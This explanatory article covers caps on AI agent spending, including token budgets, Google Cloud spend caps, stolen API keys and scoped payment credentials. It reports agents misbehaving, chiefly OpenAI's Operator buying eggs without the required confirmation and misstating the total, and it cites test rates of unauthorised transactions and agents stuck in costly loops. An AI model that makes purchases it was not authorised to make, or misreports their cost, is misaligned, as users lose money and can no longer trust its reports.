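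Reserving more than a task costs can also make the last part of the budget unusable. Khan added Token Budgets to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, and ran 40 small tasks under a 5-cent cap. Twenty-two tasks finished for a total of 4.04 cents, and the other 18 were refused. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average price. But reservations in this test were 5.64 times the real cost, or just over 1 cent per task, so the remaining money couldn't cover another reservation.

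Better estimates reduce the waste. A version that adjusts its estimate to the costs of earlier calls typically reserves about twice the real cost. Counting the tokens exactly before sending the request brings this down to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but Khan found that it delays each call by 0.7 to 3.9 seconds. Over a run of 50 calls, that adds between 35 seconds and just over three minutes. The delay would matter little for a coding agent that works overnight, but a traveller waiting for a hotel suggestion would notice it.

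A poor estimate can block other people's work too. According to the release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.84.0*, the gateway had been reserving all of the remaining budget for any request that didn't specify a maximum reply length, so one short question could lock out the rest of a team until the answer came back. LiteLLM now limits how much a single request can reserve. Its current guide also describes reservations that remain in place after their requests have finished, causing the gateway to refuse new requests needlessly. The guide's suggested workaround is to turn reservations off temporarily, though simultaneous requests may then exceed the budget.

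Developers also have to decide what should happen when the accounting fails. LiteLLM normally keeps its running totals in Redis, a fast data store. If Redis restarts from an old copy, the total can drop below what the customer has actually spent, and the customer can keep spending past the cap until the gateway corrects it. A stricter setting also checks the main database and rejects requests if it can't confirm the total in either place, so an accounting fault can stop all of a company's agents. If LiteLLM is installed without any database, the overall cap has no effect. The gateway logs one warning at startup and then keeps serving requests.

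If a single agent has a $20 budget and makes 5-cent calls, a post-call check lets it overshoot by at most 5 cents, and few people would accept delays or refused work to avoid that. A pre-call check with reservations matters more when one call could be very expensive relative to the cap, when many agents share a budget, or when the customer can't go over at all, for example because the money is prepaid.

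### Caps for a month and caps for a run

Even a precisely checked cap can apply to the wrong total. A company might allow its AI travel agents $1,000 of model use a month through one API key, the password that identifies a customer to a model provider. If one hotel search goes into a loop on the second day of the month, it can spend all the remaining money before the cap stops it. The cap then also stops every other agent using that key.

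Microsoft therefore argues for a cap on each run, meaning everything an agent and its sub-agents do for one task. TokenOps gives every run an ID and attaches it to each model call, including calls that another program or provider handles. It can then add up the cost of one hotel search even when the search involves three agents and two companies' models. Microsoft says an ordinary gateway can't do this because it counts spending by key and has no record of which calls belong together.

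LiteLLM can now limit an agent to, say, $5 or 25 iterations per session, provided each request carries an ID that links it to the others. A gateway needs this ID to enforce a per-run cap, so somebody still has to make sure that every sub-agent passes it on.

TokenOps also tries to cut costs before it stops a run. When spending reaches about 80% of the budget, it can switch to a less expensive model, shorten the prompt or tell the agent to answer with what it has. If the next call's worst-case cost would exceed the remaining budget, it first tries to limit the length of the reply. It halts the run only if these measures fail, and a person then has to restart it. Microsoft justifies this order by saying that stopping a legitimate run causes the disruption the control was meant to prevent.

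In 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that succeeded within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Microsoft compared TokenOps only with having no controls, so the trials don't show how much of the benefit came from the per-run cap rather than from cheaper models and shorter prompts. An ordinary pre-call cap might have cut costs nearly as much. The test was also small, and Microsoft ran it on its own product.

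Microsoft acknowledges that its system doesn't judge whether the money was well spent. A run that spends $1.90 of a $2 budget passes every check, even if the answer is wrong or was worth only 10 cents to the user.

### What happens to a half-finished task

All of these controls act on model calls, and by the time they block one, the agent may have done things that cost far more than the model. *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped*, a 2026 blog post from tianpan.co, describes an agent that books a flight, emails the confirmation and closes the customer's support ticket before the cap takes effect. When the customer asks who ordered the flight, the company's dashboard shows that spending has stopped.

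This happens because the framework runs every tool request in a reply before the software checks the budget for the next model call. If a single reply from the conference agent contains requests to book the room, buy a train ticket and email the organisers, all three will go ahead even if the reply used up the budget. A pre-call check can't stop them because it only blocks the next model call.

A cap can also stop an agent between two actions that only make sense together. The agent might book a non-refundable room, then reach the cap before buying the train ticket. Or it might book the same room twice by mistake and need one more model call to cancel the duplicate. That call might cost 2 cents, but if the cap blocks it, the traveller pays $900 for a room nobody will use.

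The post on tianpan.co criticizes the use of cost as a measure of risk. A request to delete a customer's record might take 100 tokens, while 50,000 tokens of reasoning might change nothing outside the conversation. The post proposes a second budget, for actions, that counts those that are hard to undo more heavily. An agent that had used 80% of its tokens could no longer email a customer, though it could still run a harmless search at 99%. The post offers no test of this idea, and a fixed threshold might block the email that would complete the job. Developers would also have to classify every tool by hand.

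A simpler measure would reserve money for the rest of the task. Before the agent books the room, the software could set aside enough for the calls needed to confirm the booking, report it to the traveller and cancel it if something is wrong. If the budget can't cover those calls, the agent stops before paying the hotel. The software would have to estimate roughly how many calls the rest of the task will take, which is much harder than estimating the price of one call.

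If a run ends in the middle of an action, a good record can help prevent the action from being repeated by mistake. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that permanently records what an agent is about to do before the agent contacts an outside service. If the agent crashes before the service replies, the system marks the result as unknown instead of assuming that the action failed, and it doesn't resend the request. If the service provides receipts, the system can look one up to find out what happened.

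For the traveller whose run ended just after the agent submitted the booking form, the system could report that the hotel may already have taken the payment, instead of showing an error that could lead the traveller to try again. Zhang doesn't claim that the system can undo irreversible actions. If the hotel charged for a room the traveller doesn't want, the traveller will have to ask the hotel for a refund.

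## Google Cloud's move from billing alerts to spend caps

A company's budget check covers only the calls that pass through its own software. If a thief copies the company's API key and calls the model directly, the check never runs, but the company still gets the bill. The provider handles every call charged to the account, so a limit on the provider's side can cover these calls too. Google Cloud, which rents out computing and AI models, has long let customers set budgets that send alerts. In July 2026 it added budgets that block further use of a few services.

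### Why an alert can arrive after the money is gone

Cloud companies work out the bill after the customer has used the service. When a program sends a request to a model, the service records the usage, such as the number of tokens. A billing system then collects these records, applies prices, subtracts discounts and credits, and updates the customer's total. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs usually appear on the customer's reports within a day but sometimes take longer.

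Google's older budgets use these totals. According to Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts*, the customer chooses an amount, a period and what to include, from a single service to the whole account. Google sends an email when the actual or forecast cost passes a set percentage of the budget. Customers can also write a program that receives the alert and turns off billing for a project, Google's term for a group of related resources. This makes the alert a kind of cap, but the program can't act until the alert arrives.

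In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, Wang, a student, describes being billed £11,550 by Google after setting a budget alert at £5. As a birthday surprise, she used Google's Vertex AI platform to fine-tune a model (train an existing one further) on her chat history with her boyfriend, so that it would reply to him the way she does. She expected this to cost $150 to $200 and had $300 in free credits. The job ran for about four hours at night. She learned what she owed from an email the next morning, and the budget alert arrived several hours after that. Google later cancelled three quarters of the bill, leaving her with £2,887.72 to pay from a monthly stipend of €425.

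At the job's average rate, it took about six seconds to spend £5. Even an instant alert would have reached Wang in the middle of the night, when she was probably asleep.

The free credits may have delayed the alert further. By default, an alerts-only budget subtracts credits, including free trial credits, before it compares spending with the threshold. If Wang kept that default, her £5 alert couldn't go off until the $300 in credits had run out.

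She most needed a price estimate before the job started. No AI agent was involved, but people do ask agents to run jobs like this one, and an agent could have estimated the cost from the size of the chat history, the number of times the training would go through it, and the price. The bill came to about $15,500, so even an estimate ten times too low would have been around five times her free credits, which is reason enough for an agent to ask before going ahead.

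### What the new caps block

*Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced the spend caps on 28 July as a public preview, which customers could use before Google considered the caps finished. Each cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. Four services are eligible: the Gemini API, which gives programs access to Google's models; the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI; and Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, which run customers' own programs.

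To avoid waiting for the final bill, Google estimates the cost of these services from usage and list prices. It sends emails when the estimate passes 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap. Once the estimate exceeds the cap, Google blocks new requests to that service in that project. Requests already in progress finish, and the customer pays for them. Fixed charges, such as storage, also continue.

The estimate ignores discounts and credits, so a company with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap loses access after spending $800. A customer with $300 in free credits and a $100 cap loses access after $100 of usage, before owing anything. For someone in Wang's position, such a cap is much safer than an alert that triggers only after the credits run out.

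It is less clear that a cap would have stopped her fine-tuning job. If Google treats such a job as one request in progress, the job would have finished and she would have owed the full £11,550. If Google can interrupt it, a cap that took effect ten minutes late would have allowed about £480 in charges during the delay.

The announcement says that a block stays in place until somebody lifts it, but according to Google Cloud's documentation, all caps reset at the start of the next month and blocked services start working again. If a faulty agent hits a $1,000 cap on 20 July and is still retrying on 1 August, it can spend another $1,000.

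Once a customer lifts a cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless the customer raises the amount. A company that hits its cap on the 10th and lifts it to finish an urgent job can end up with no cap for the next three weeks. Moving a project to a different billing account removes its caps and unblocks any service they had paused.

Account administrators and anyone with the right permission on the project can lift a cap, so it limits an agent's spending only if the agent has no authority to change it.

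The caps' narrow scope also means they don't limit an agent's total spending. An agent that uses the Gemini API and Cloud Run under separate $500 caps can spend $1,000, plus whatever it spends on services that can't have a cap. An alerts-only budget can cover the whole account, so a customer who wants to track total spending still needs one.

### How much a ten-minute delay lets through

The caps take effect after a delay. Nambi says caps on AI services trigger "within minutes", but according to the documentation, caps on any service without a fast cost estimate rely on the usual billing data. Google advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford, because they have to pay for any overshoot.

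The overshoot is roughly the spending rate times the delay, plus the cost of finishing requests already in progress. A ten-minute delay adds $1 for an agent that spends $6 an hour, and far more for a fast loop.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour, and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live business transactions.

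At $50,000 an hour, a ten-minute delay lets through about $8,300 in charges. With a $1,000 cap, the company would have paid about $9,300. Lowering the cap to $100 would have reduced the bill only to about $8,400, so Google's advice to set the cap slightly low is little use against a loop this fast. The company would still have saved more than $40,000, assuming the calls went to a service that supports caps.

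An alert would have worked only if it arrived quickly and someone was ready to act on it. At this rate the agent spent its first $500 in 36 seconds. If an email had gone out then and an engineer had needed half an hour to find the agent and shut it down, the bill would have been about $25,500. If the billing data had taken a day to arrive, the alert would have come long after the loop ended.

A pre-call check on the agent itself would have kept the bill much lower. At about $3.30 per call, a $20 task budget would have stopped the agent after six calls. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recommends such a budget and a limit on the rate of calls.

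A rate limit also reduces how much an agent can overspend before a delayed cap takes effect. Zuplo's *API Cost Protection*, a guide from a company that sells such controls, uses a limit of 500 requests an hour as an example. At that rate and $3.30 a call, the accounting agent could have spent only about $275 during a ten-minute delay. The rate limit isn't enough by itself, though, because the agent could still spend nearly $40,000 a day.

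Better judgement by the agent could have prevented the problem. Churchill writes that the agent found a corrupted entry in a ledger, called a formatting tool that failed, and then kept trying to correct the entry. A human bookkeeper would have tried a few times, then flagged the entry and moved on, knowing without being told that a single bad entry wasn't worth $50,000.

According to Churchill, the agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases, which would explain how a loop disrupted real transactions. A spending cap limits that kind of damage only by ending the loop sooner.

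### Stolen keys

A startup of three developers in Mexico usually paid about $180 a month for Google services. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*, which draws on reporting by The Register, says that someone used the startup's API key to make $82,314 worth of AI requests between 11 and 12 February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* gives the period as 48 hours. The thief sent the requests straight to Google's models, so neither the startup's own software nor an agent's judgement could have stopped them.

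The thief spent about $1,715 an hour on average. If an alert had gone out immediately at $200 and the developers had disabled the key within an hour, their bill would have been about $1,900. If late billing data had delayed the alert by a day, they would have owed more than $41,000 by the time it arrived. A $500 cap with a ten-minute delay would have held the bill to just under $800, about 1% of the actual charge.

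When the developers asked for help, Google referred them to its shared responsibility model, under which customers must protect their own keys. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that one developer replied that such a jump was not "normal variability" and argued that cloud companies should halt or verify usage when it reaches abnormal levels. Google's July release partly addresses this. It includes a tool that compares a project's daily AI costs with its history and lists the three items behind an unusual rise, but the tool only sends an alert.

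Accounts differ on whether the startup had exposed its key, but developers can easily do so without realising the danger. The security company Truffle Security found 2,863 active Google keys on the public internet that also worked with Gemini, according to Techzine. Many developers had created these keys for services such as Google Maps, where the key can be visible in a website's code. If someone later adds Gemini to the same project, a key that was fairly harmless can then be used to run up AI charges. Google says it now detects leaked keys and blocks them from using Gemini.

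Thieves can also spend much faster than this. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), one thief used stolen keys to supply Jet Night, an underground service that sells access to AI models for about $60 a month. The thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

The table multiplies each incident's average rate by two delays. Ten minutes is an illustrative delay for a cap, and eight hours represents a night when nobody reads the alert.

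| Incident | Average spending per hour | Spending in 10 minutes | Spending in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen Gemini key | $1,715 | $290 | $13,700 |
| Fine-tuning job | £2,888 | £480 | £11,550 (the job ended after 4 hours) |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | $8,300 | $400,000 |
| Key used to supply Jet Night | $125,000 | $20,800 | $1 million |

Help Net Security describes a group of thieves who avoided victims' security alerts by testing stolen keys with requests too small to trigger them. Free credits can also hide a theft. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that attackers stole a key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 worth of free credits before anyone noticed weeks later. In such a case, a budget that subtracts credits could show no spending, while one that uses list prices would show the full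 $600,000.

A cap works against a thief who has only an API key, but one who takes over an account with permission to manage budgets could lift the cap. Help Net Security reports that some intruders created extra accounts to keep their access, and one disguised its account as an internal tool for reducing bills.

### When the cap shuts down a working service

The cap would have blocked the startup's own product along with the thief, because it applies to everyone using that service in the project. The developers could have replaced the key and lifted the cap, but Google Cloud says services may take up to an hour to return to normal. Until then, the product's AI features would not have worked for customers.

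A cap can cause the same trouble when nothing is wrong. Suppose an online shop runs its website on Cloud Run with a monthly cap of $5,000. In December, extra visitors push the cost to $300 a day, and the shop reaches the cap on the 17th. The shop sells $4,000 an hour, so if someone lifts the cap after half an hour and the website takes another hour to recover, it loses $6,000 in sales. Running the website for the rest of the month would have cost another $4,300. The owner would gladly have paid that, so the cap was well below the implicit limit that month.

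Banks have a similar problem with the agents they use internally. The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents*, citing Reuters, says US banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews in case they have to shut an agent down. A bank that stops its fraud-detection agent to cut computing costs could lose much more to fraud than it saves.

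This helps explain why cloud companies relied on alerts for so long. For trusted business customers who would rather pay more than have their service interrupted, Zuplo recommends soft limits, which let requests continue and bill for the excess. Slow billing data probably mattered too, since a cap that takes effect a day late gives customers little protection. Cloud companies also earn money when customers use more than they meant to, although angry customers and refunds offset some of that.

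Nambi suggests trying the new caps on test and development projects, where an outage does little harm. A company can put experimental agents in a separate project with a low cap, and set a much higher cap on the project that serves its customers, with someone on call to answer the alerts. If Wang's £5 had been a cap on a test project, triggering it by mistake would at worst have left a birthday present unfinished.

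## Unwanted spending below the limit: $31 eggs and a run of $5 charges

A spending cap is most useful against enormous bills, such as the $82,314 that a thief ran up with a stolen Google key. But an agent can also waste money in amounts far too small to reach any cap its owner is likely to set. Two journalists have described this happening to them. In one case the agent made a purchase nobody had asked for, and in the other it set off nearly a hundred small charges totaling almost $500.

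### Operator buys a dozen eggs

Operator was an early OpenAI agent that used websites by clicking and typing in its own browser. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates the episode to 7 February 2025.

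Operator had to log in to grocery delivery services to search them, so Fowler supplied his logins, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved in those accounts. It found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but Operator switched to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

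The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery added $7.99, service fees $4, a priority fee $3, a tip $3 and a bag 25 cents, for a total of $31.43. Operator reported a total of $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees.

Fowler wanted to know a price and hadn't asked Operator to buy anything, so his implicit limit for the purchase was zero. Even if he had wanted the eggs, Operator chose badly. Four dozen from Mercato would have met the minimum order and cost $23.96 before fees, and a person looking for the cheapest eggs would hardly pay extra for priority delivery.

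A card limit would not have helped, because any limit high enough for a normal week's groceries would also allow a $31 order. The alert on Fowler's phone was prompt, but Operator had already placed the order.

The approval step should have prevented the purchase. When OpenAI launched Operator, it said the agent should request the user's approval before submitting an order, but Operator bought the eggs without doing so. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake, that the company was examining why it occasionally skipped confirmations, and that it had begun making the confirmation requirements stricter.

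OpenAI's own tests had shown that this could happen. The *Operator System Card* (2025), published two weeks before the purchase, reports a trial of 607 tasks in which Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI had also tried the agent without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors, including a wrong item in a food order. It estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. Part of the remaining risk was that OpenAI relied on training to make the model ask, so a purchase could go through if the model didn't.

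Later versions did better on purchases. In an addendum that May, OpenAI (2025) reported that a new version of Operator asked for confirmation 94% of the time overall and before every financial transaction in the test set. For Operator's successor, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91% overall and 100% for financial transactions.

An agent that scores perfectly on one set of tests can still fail on harder ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions meant to provoke mistakes. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra on its own and 4.3% when OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask for approval. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. Ordinary users should see far fewer failures, but a household that lets an agent do all its shopping could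 still expect an occasional unauthorised purchase.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, now recommends that agents always ask immediately before confirming a financial transaction, with no exception for small amounts. It also recommends doing as much safe work as possible before asking, so an agent making a purchase should ask at checkout, when it can give the user an actual price. But that price has to be correct. If Operator had asked Fowler to approve $19.68 and he had agreed, he would still have paid $31.43.

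### Codex and the automatic top-ups

In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes a slower loss. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, normally spent little on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. After a glitch erased his chats, he reinstalled the app and asked Codex to revive an ambitious project. The agent got into a loop, reviewing the same data on a computer he accessed remotely. He was in Europe for two weeks with a poor connection and didn't check on it.

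When he got home, he found that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, sometimes more than 20 times a day. The charges totaled just under $500. A single $5 charge for an AI service looks normal on a card statement, and no card issuer would decline it for being too large.

The charges were automatic top-ups. A prepaid balance is normally a hard cap, since the agent has to stop when the credit runs out. An automatic top-up removes that cap by buying more credit. According to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, the user chooses a minimum balance and a target balance. When the balance drops below the minimum, the top-up buys enough credits to reach the target. For example, with a minimum of 100 credits, a target of 500 and a balance of 40, it buys 460.

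These settings control the size of each purchase but not how many there are. After *k* top-ups of *a* dollars each, the user has paid *k* × *a* dollars, and *k* can keep growing as long as the agent runs and the card works.

OpenAI now lets users set a monthly maximum on automatic purchases. Albergotti had never set a limit on his top-ups and advises readers to do so. A $50 maximum would have stopped his top-ups after the tenth, in less than half a day at his worst rate. The maximum doesn't apply to credits that users buy by hand, so someone who reaches it can still choose to buy more.

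A user might instead save an instruction such as "ask me before using credits". OpenAI warns that this doesn't add an approval step to billing, so OpenAI can still charge for credits without asking.

Albergotti asked for a refund, passing messages between Codex and OpenAI's customer support chatbot, and didn't get one. Under its current rules, OpenAI will review credits a customer has already used only if there was a billing error or someone used the account without permission. A runaway task would not normally count as either, because the agent did use the tokens and the customer had agreed to the top-ups.

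Larger top-ups can make the same problem more expensive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, had an account that bought another $1,000 of credit whenever it ran out. He was at dinner when he noticed that a weekend of coding had cost him $1,000. Many of his employees need approval to exceed their spending limits, but he has no limit.

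Jenkins blamed part of the waste on the agent's mistakes and part on his own habit of encouraging it. He would tell it he liked what it was doing and wanted more, until the project became something he didn't want. He had in effect approved each step, so having the agent ask him more often might not have saved much money unless it included the running total.

### How much unwanted spending a cap allows

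The size of the problem depends on three amounts. Let *r* be the implicit limit, *c* the hard cap, and *s* the amount the agent tries to spend. If the cap works perfectly, the agent spends *s* or *c*, whichever is smaller. Then

overspending within the cap = max(0, min(*s*, *c*) − *r*).

The formula takes the maximum with zero because spending less than the implicit limit isn't overspending. If the cap is above the implicit limit, the most the agent can overspend is *c* − *r*.

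For Fowler's eggs, *s* was $31.43 and *r* was zero, so the whole $31.43 was overspending. If he had been willing to pay up to $20 for the eggs, the overspending would have been $11.43. Lowering his card limit from $5,000 to $50 would not change either amount.

The three amounts have to cover the same spending. For Albergotti's project, *s* was nearly $500. Each top-up was $5, but the project as a whole had no cap, so the overspending was *s* − *r*. If he would have accepted spending $60 on the work, the overspending was almost $440.

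A cap blocks acceptable spending when a task costs more than the cap, *c*, but no more than the highest acceptable cost, *r*.

Suppose a household gives its shopping agent a card with a cap of $50 per purchase and asks it to buy three things:

| Purchase | Implicit limit | Most the agent can overspend | Can the cap block an acceptable purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone cable | $6 | $44 | No |
| Bouquet | $40 | $10 | No |
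| Week's groceries | $90 | $0 | Yes, if they cost more than $50 |

Changing the cap makes one of the two problems worse or leaves it unsolved. At $90, the agent can buy the groceries, but it can also overspend by $84 on the cable and $50 on the bouquet. At $6, it can't overspend on anything, but it probably can't buy the bouquet or the groceries. A cap of $40 is slightly better than $50 because it reduces the possible overspending from $54 to $34 and still allows any acceptable bouquet, but the household can work that out only if it already knows all three implicit limits.

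The formula also misses some waste below the limit. If the agent pays $38 for a bouquet that another florist sells for $25, the overspending is zero because the price is within the $40 limit. The household would still rather have the $13, so an agent that treats the implicit limit as a target will disappoint them.

### Four ways to tighten the limit

A person could replace the single cap with a cap on each task, each category of spending, or the total over a period, or with a rule that large charges need approval. The table applies each option to the two journalists' cases.

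| Remedy | The $31.43 eggs | The $5 top-ups | What somebody has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per task | Stops them if the cap is below $31.43 | Stops them if it counts every top-up for the project | The implicit limit for each task |
| Cap per category | Probably allows them | Stops them early if AI services have a low cap of their own | An acceptable amount for the whole category |
| Cumulative cap | Probably allows them | Stops them at the chosen total | Acceptable spending over the period |
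| Approval above a threshold | Asks if the threshold is below $31.43 | Allows them if the threshold is $5 or more | How large a charge can go ahead without a question |

With per-task caps of $6, $40 and $90, the household's agent could buy all three things at any acceptable price without overspending on any. But these caps are just the implicit limits written down, so someone still has to work out a figure for every errand.

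Even a rough estimate is useful. If every estimate is 25% too high, the groceries go through and the agent can overspend by at most $34 across the three purchases, compared with $54 under the single $50 cap. If every estimate is 25% too low, the caps can block all three purchases, so it makes sense to guess a little high.

Setting the cap before the work begins also keeps an agent that gets stuck in a loop from raising its own budget, provided that other software enforces the cap. That software needs to check the real price. A $25 cap checked against Operator's figure of $19.68 would have allowed the eggs, but a card issuer with the same cap would have declined the $31.43 charge.

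In Fowler's case, the right cap was easy to find. It was zero, because a request to look for something doesn't normally include permission to buy it. He could have enforced that cap by giving Operator a login for an account with no saved card. He would have had to open another account, and to enter a card number later if he decided to buy.

A **cap per category** lets the user make one estimate for many tasks, which works well when the tasks cost similar amounts. Albergotti's spending on AI had been low, so he could have set a cap for AI services a little above his usual bill and caught the loop early.

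Groceries are harder because a carton of eggs and a week's shopping belong to the same category and can come from the same store. A cap that allows the $90 weekly shopping also allows the $31 eggs. Narrower categories solve this only by getting closer to individual tasks, and someone has to set a cap for each one.

A cumulative cap, which limits total spending over a period, suits repeated small charges. Google Cloud has monthly caps, and some payment mandates for agents set a budget across several purchases. A total is usually easier to predict than a single purchase because high and low prices partly cancel out. If an agent makes 30 unrelated purchases a month, with an average acceptable price of $10 and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the prices vary) of $8, the monthly total averages $300 with a standard deviation of $8 × √30, or about $44. The standard deviation therefore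 falls from 80% of the average for one purchase to about 15% for the month.

The household could then set a monthly cap of $390, about two standard deviations above the average, and would rarely find it too low. But in a month when the household needs only $100 of shopping, the agent could waste $290. The money can also run out early. Lichtenberg mentions reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding within four months. If that budget had been a hard cap, the company would have had to raise it or do without the tools until January.

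A daily limit on top-ups would stop an account from topping up more than 20 times a day, which is plainly abnormal, but even three $5 top-ups a day add up to $450 in 30 days. Albergotti says his trouble began about a month before he discovered it, so a daily limit might have spread out the loss without reducing it much.

A familiar spending control requires approval only above a threshold, so an employee can buy a stapler but must ask about a laptop. It fails when a person or program makes many purchases below the threshold.

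Amazon had this problem with children's games long before shopping agents existed. According to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2014), Amazon at first let children buy virtual coins and similar items without a password. In March 2012 it began to require one for single charges over $20, but children could still make as many smaller purchases as they liked. One mother reported $358.42 in unauthorised charges. A child could reach that total with 18 purchases of $20 or less.

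Amazon's approvals could also cover far more than the parent meant to approve. The FTC alleged that from early 2013, entering the password for one purchase often let the child make unlimited further purchases for 15 minutes to an hour. Amazon didn't tell parents about this. A court later agreed that charging parents without their consent broke the law, and Amazon made more than $70 million in refunds available, according to the FTC.

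If software outside Operator had enforced it, a $20 threshold would have caught Fowler's eggs but none of Albergotti's top-ups. A $4 threshold would have caught both the eggs and the top-ups, but it would have meant more than 20 questions on a bad day, and people who get that many tend to stop reading them.

A better rule would require approval whenever the total spent since the last approval reaches a set amount. With a $25 threshold, Albergotti would have received a request at the fifth top-up. If he had missed it because of his poor connection, the top-ups would have stopped and he would have lost about $25. In a month with only $20 of top-ups, he would have received no requests.

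Under this rule, the user chooses how much to risk between questions, then decides whether to continue after seeing what the work has cost so far. Nobody has to estimate in advance what the project is worth. The rule takes some of the user's time, and a task that needs the user's answer overnight has to wait until morning.

The right threshold depends on how much the user minds being asked and how likely a purchase is to be unwanted. Suppose the user would pay 50 cents to avoid a question, and 2% of purchases are unwanted and a complete loss. Asking is then worthwhile only for purchases above $25 ($0.50 ÷ 0.02). It saves an average of 63 cents on a $31.43 purchase but only 40 cents on a $20 one.

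That 2% is an average over very different requests. When a user has asked only for a price, almost any purchase is unwanted, and the agent should ask before spending even $2. But a question is mostly a nuisance when the user orders the same $60 of groceries every Friday. A fixed threshold gets both cases wrong. OpenAI says in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model fills in routine gaps from context but waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. This rule is more sensible than any single dollar amount, but to follow it the model has to judge whether this user would mind this purchase, and a fixed threshold was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

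## Payment credentials limited to one seller, one amount and one deadline

Operator reported a total of $19.68 for the eggs it bought for Geoffrey Fowler, but the real charge was $31.43. If the agent could have paid only with a scoped payment credential, it could not have paid until he approved a purchase, and if he had approved $19.68, the $31.43 charge would have failed.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol is an open standard for purchases of this kind. According to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the payment company Stripe created it with OpenAI and Meta. It covers orders from cart to payment, and its "delegated payment" rules let a shop charge a buyer's card within set limits without receiving the card number. Stripe calls its version of the credential a Shared Payment Token, which is unrelated to the tokens in a model's bill.

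### How an approval becomes a payment

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a waterproof jacket in a medium, and it finds one for $80 including delivery. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* and the protocol's checkout rules, the purchase then works like this:

1. ChatGPT opens a checkout session with the shop. This is a record of one order, with its items, delivery details and total.
2. The buyer checks the order, confirms the delivery details and chooses a card.
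3. OpenAI sends the card details to the shop's payment company, along with an allowance, which is a list of limits on how the shop may use the card.
4. The payment company stores the card details and returns a credential, an ID that stands for the card and its limits.
5. OpenAI passes the credential to the shop, which uses it to collect the money.

The allowance has six fields. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the technical reference for this step, makes all six compulsory.

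| Field | What it fixes | For the jacket |
|---|---|---|
| `max_amount` | The most the shop can charge | 8000 (in cents) |
| `currency` | The currency of the charge | US dollars |
| `merchant_id` | The seller | The outdoor shop |
| `checkout_session_id` | The order | This order |
| `expires_at` | The deadline | 30 minutes from now |
| `reason` | The pattern of use | `one_time`, the only value available |

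The payment company checks the limits when the shop tries to collect. Large retailers that store card details themselves can also issue the credential. In that case the retailer enforces the limit on its own charges, so the buyer has to trust the retailer or dispute the charge afterwards.

OpenAI, not the payment company, chooses the limits, and Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* says the maximum should match the order total. OpenAI's request must include the card, the allowance and some fraud scores, but not proof that the buyer agreed. The credential therefore protects the buyer much better from a shop that overcharges or a thief who copies the credential than from a fault in ChatGPT. If ChatGPT skipped the second step, the payment company would have no obvious way to tell.

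Stripe's version makes the deadline optional, according to *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, so a developer who leaves it out gets a credential limited by amount and seller but not by time. The agent's operator can cancel a credential any time before the seller uses it, and Stripe notifies the operator when the seller does.

### Five charges against an $80 credential

The table shows what should happen if different charges reach the payment company after the buyer approves the jacket.

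| Attempted charge | Result | Limit that applies |
|---|---|---|
| The shop charges $95 | Fails | Maximum amount |
| The shop charges $80, then another $20 | The second charge fails | Maximum amount and single use |
| A different shop charges $60 | Fails | Seller |
| The shop charges $80 after 40 minutes | Fails | Deadline |
| The shop charges $79 for the jacket in a small | Goes through | None |

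OpenAI's specification lists error codes for problems in issuing a credential, such as an invalid card, but none for a charge above the maximum, so how such a charge is refused depends on the payment company. Lago, whose billing software works with Stripe's credentials, explains that a payment fails if the credential is invalid, expired or exhausted. The seller then needs a new credential to collect the money.

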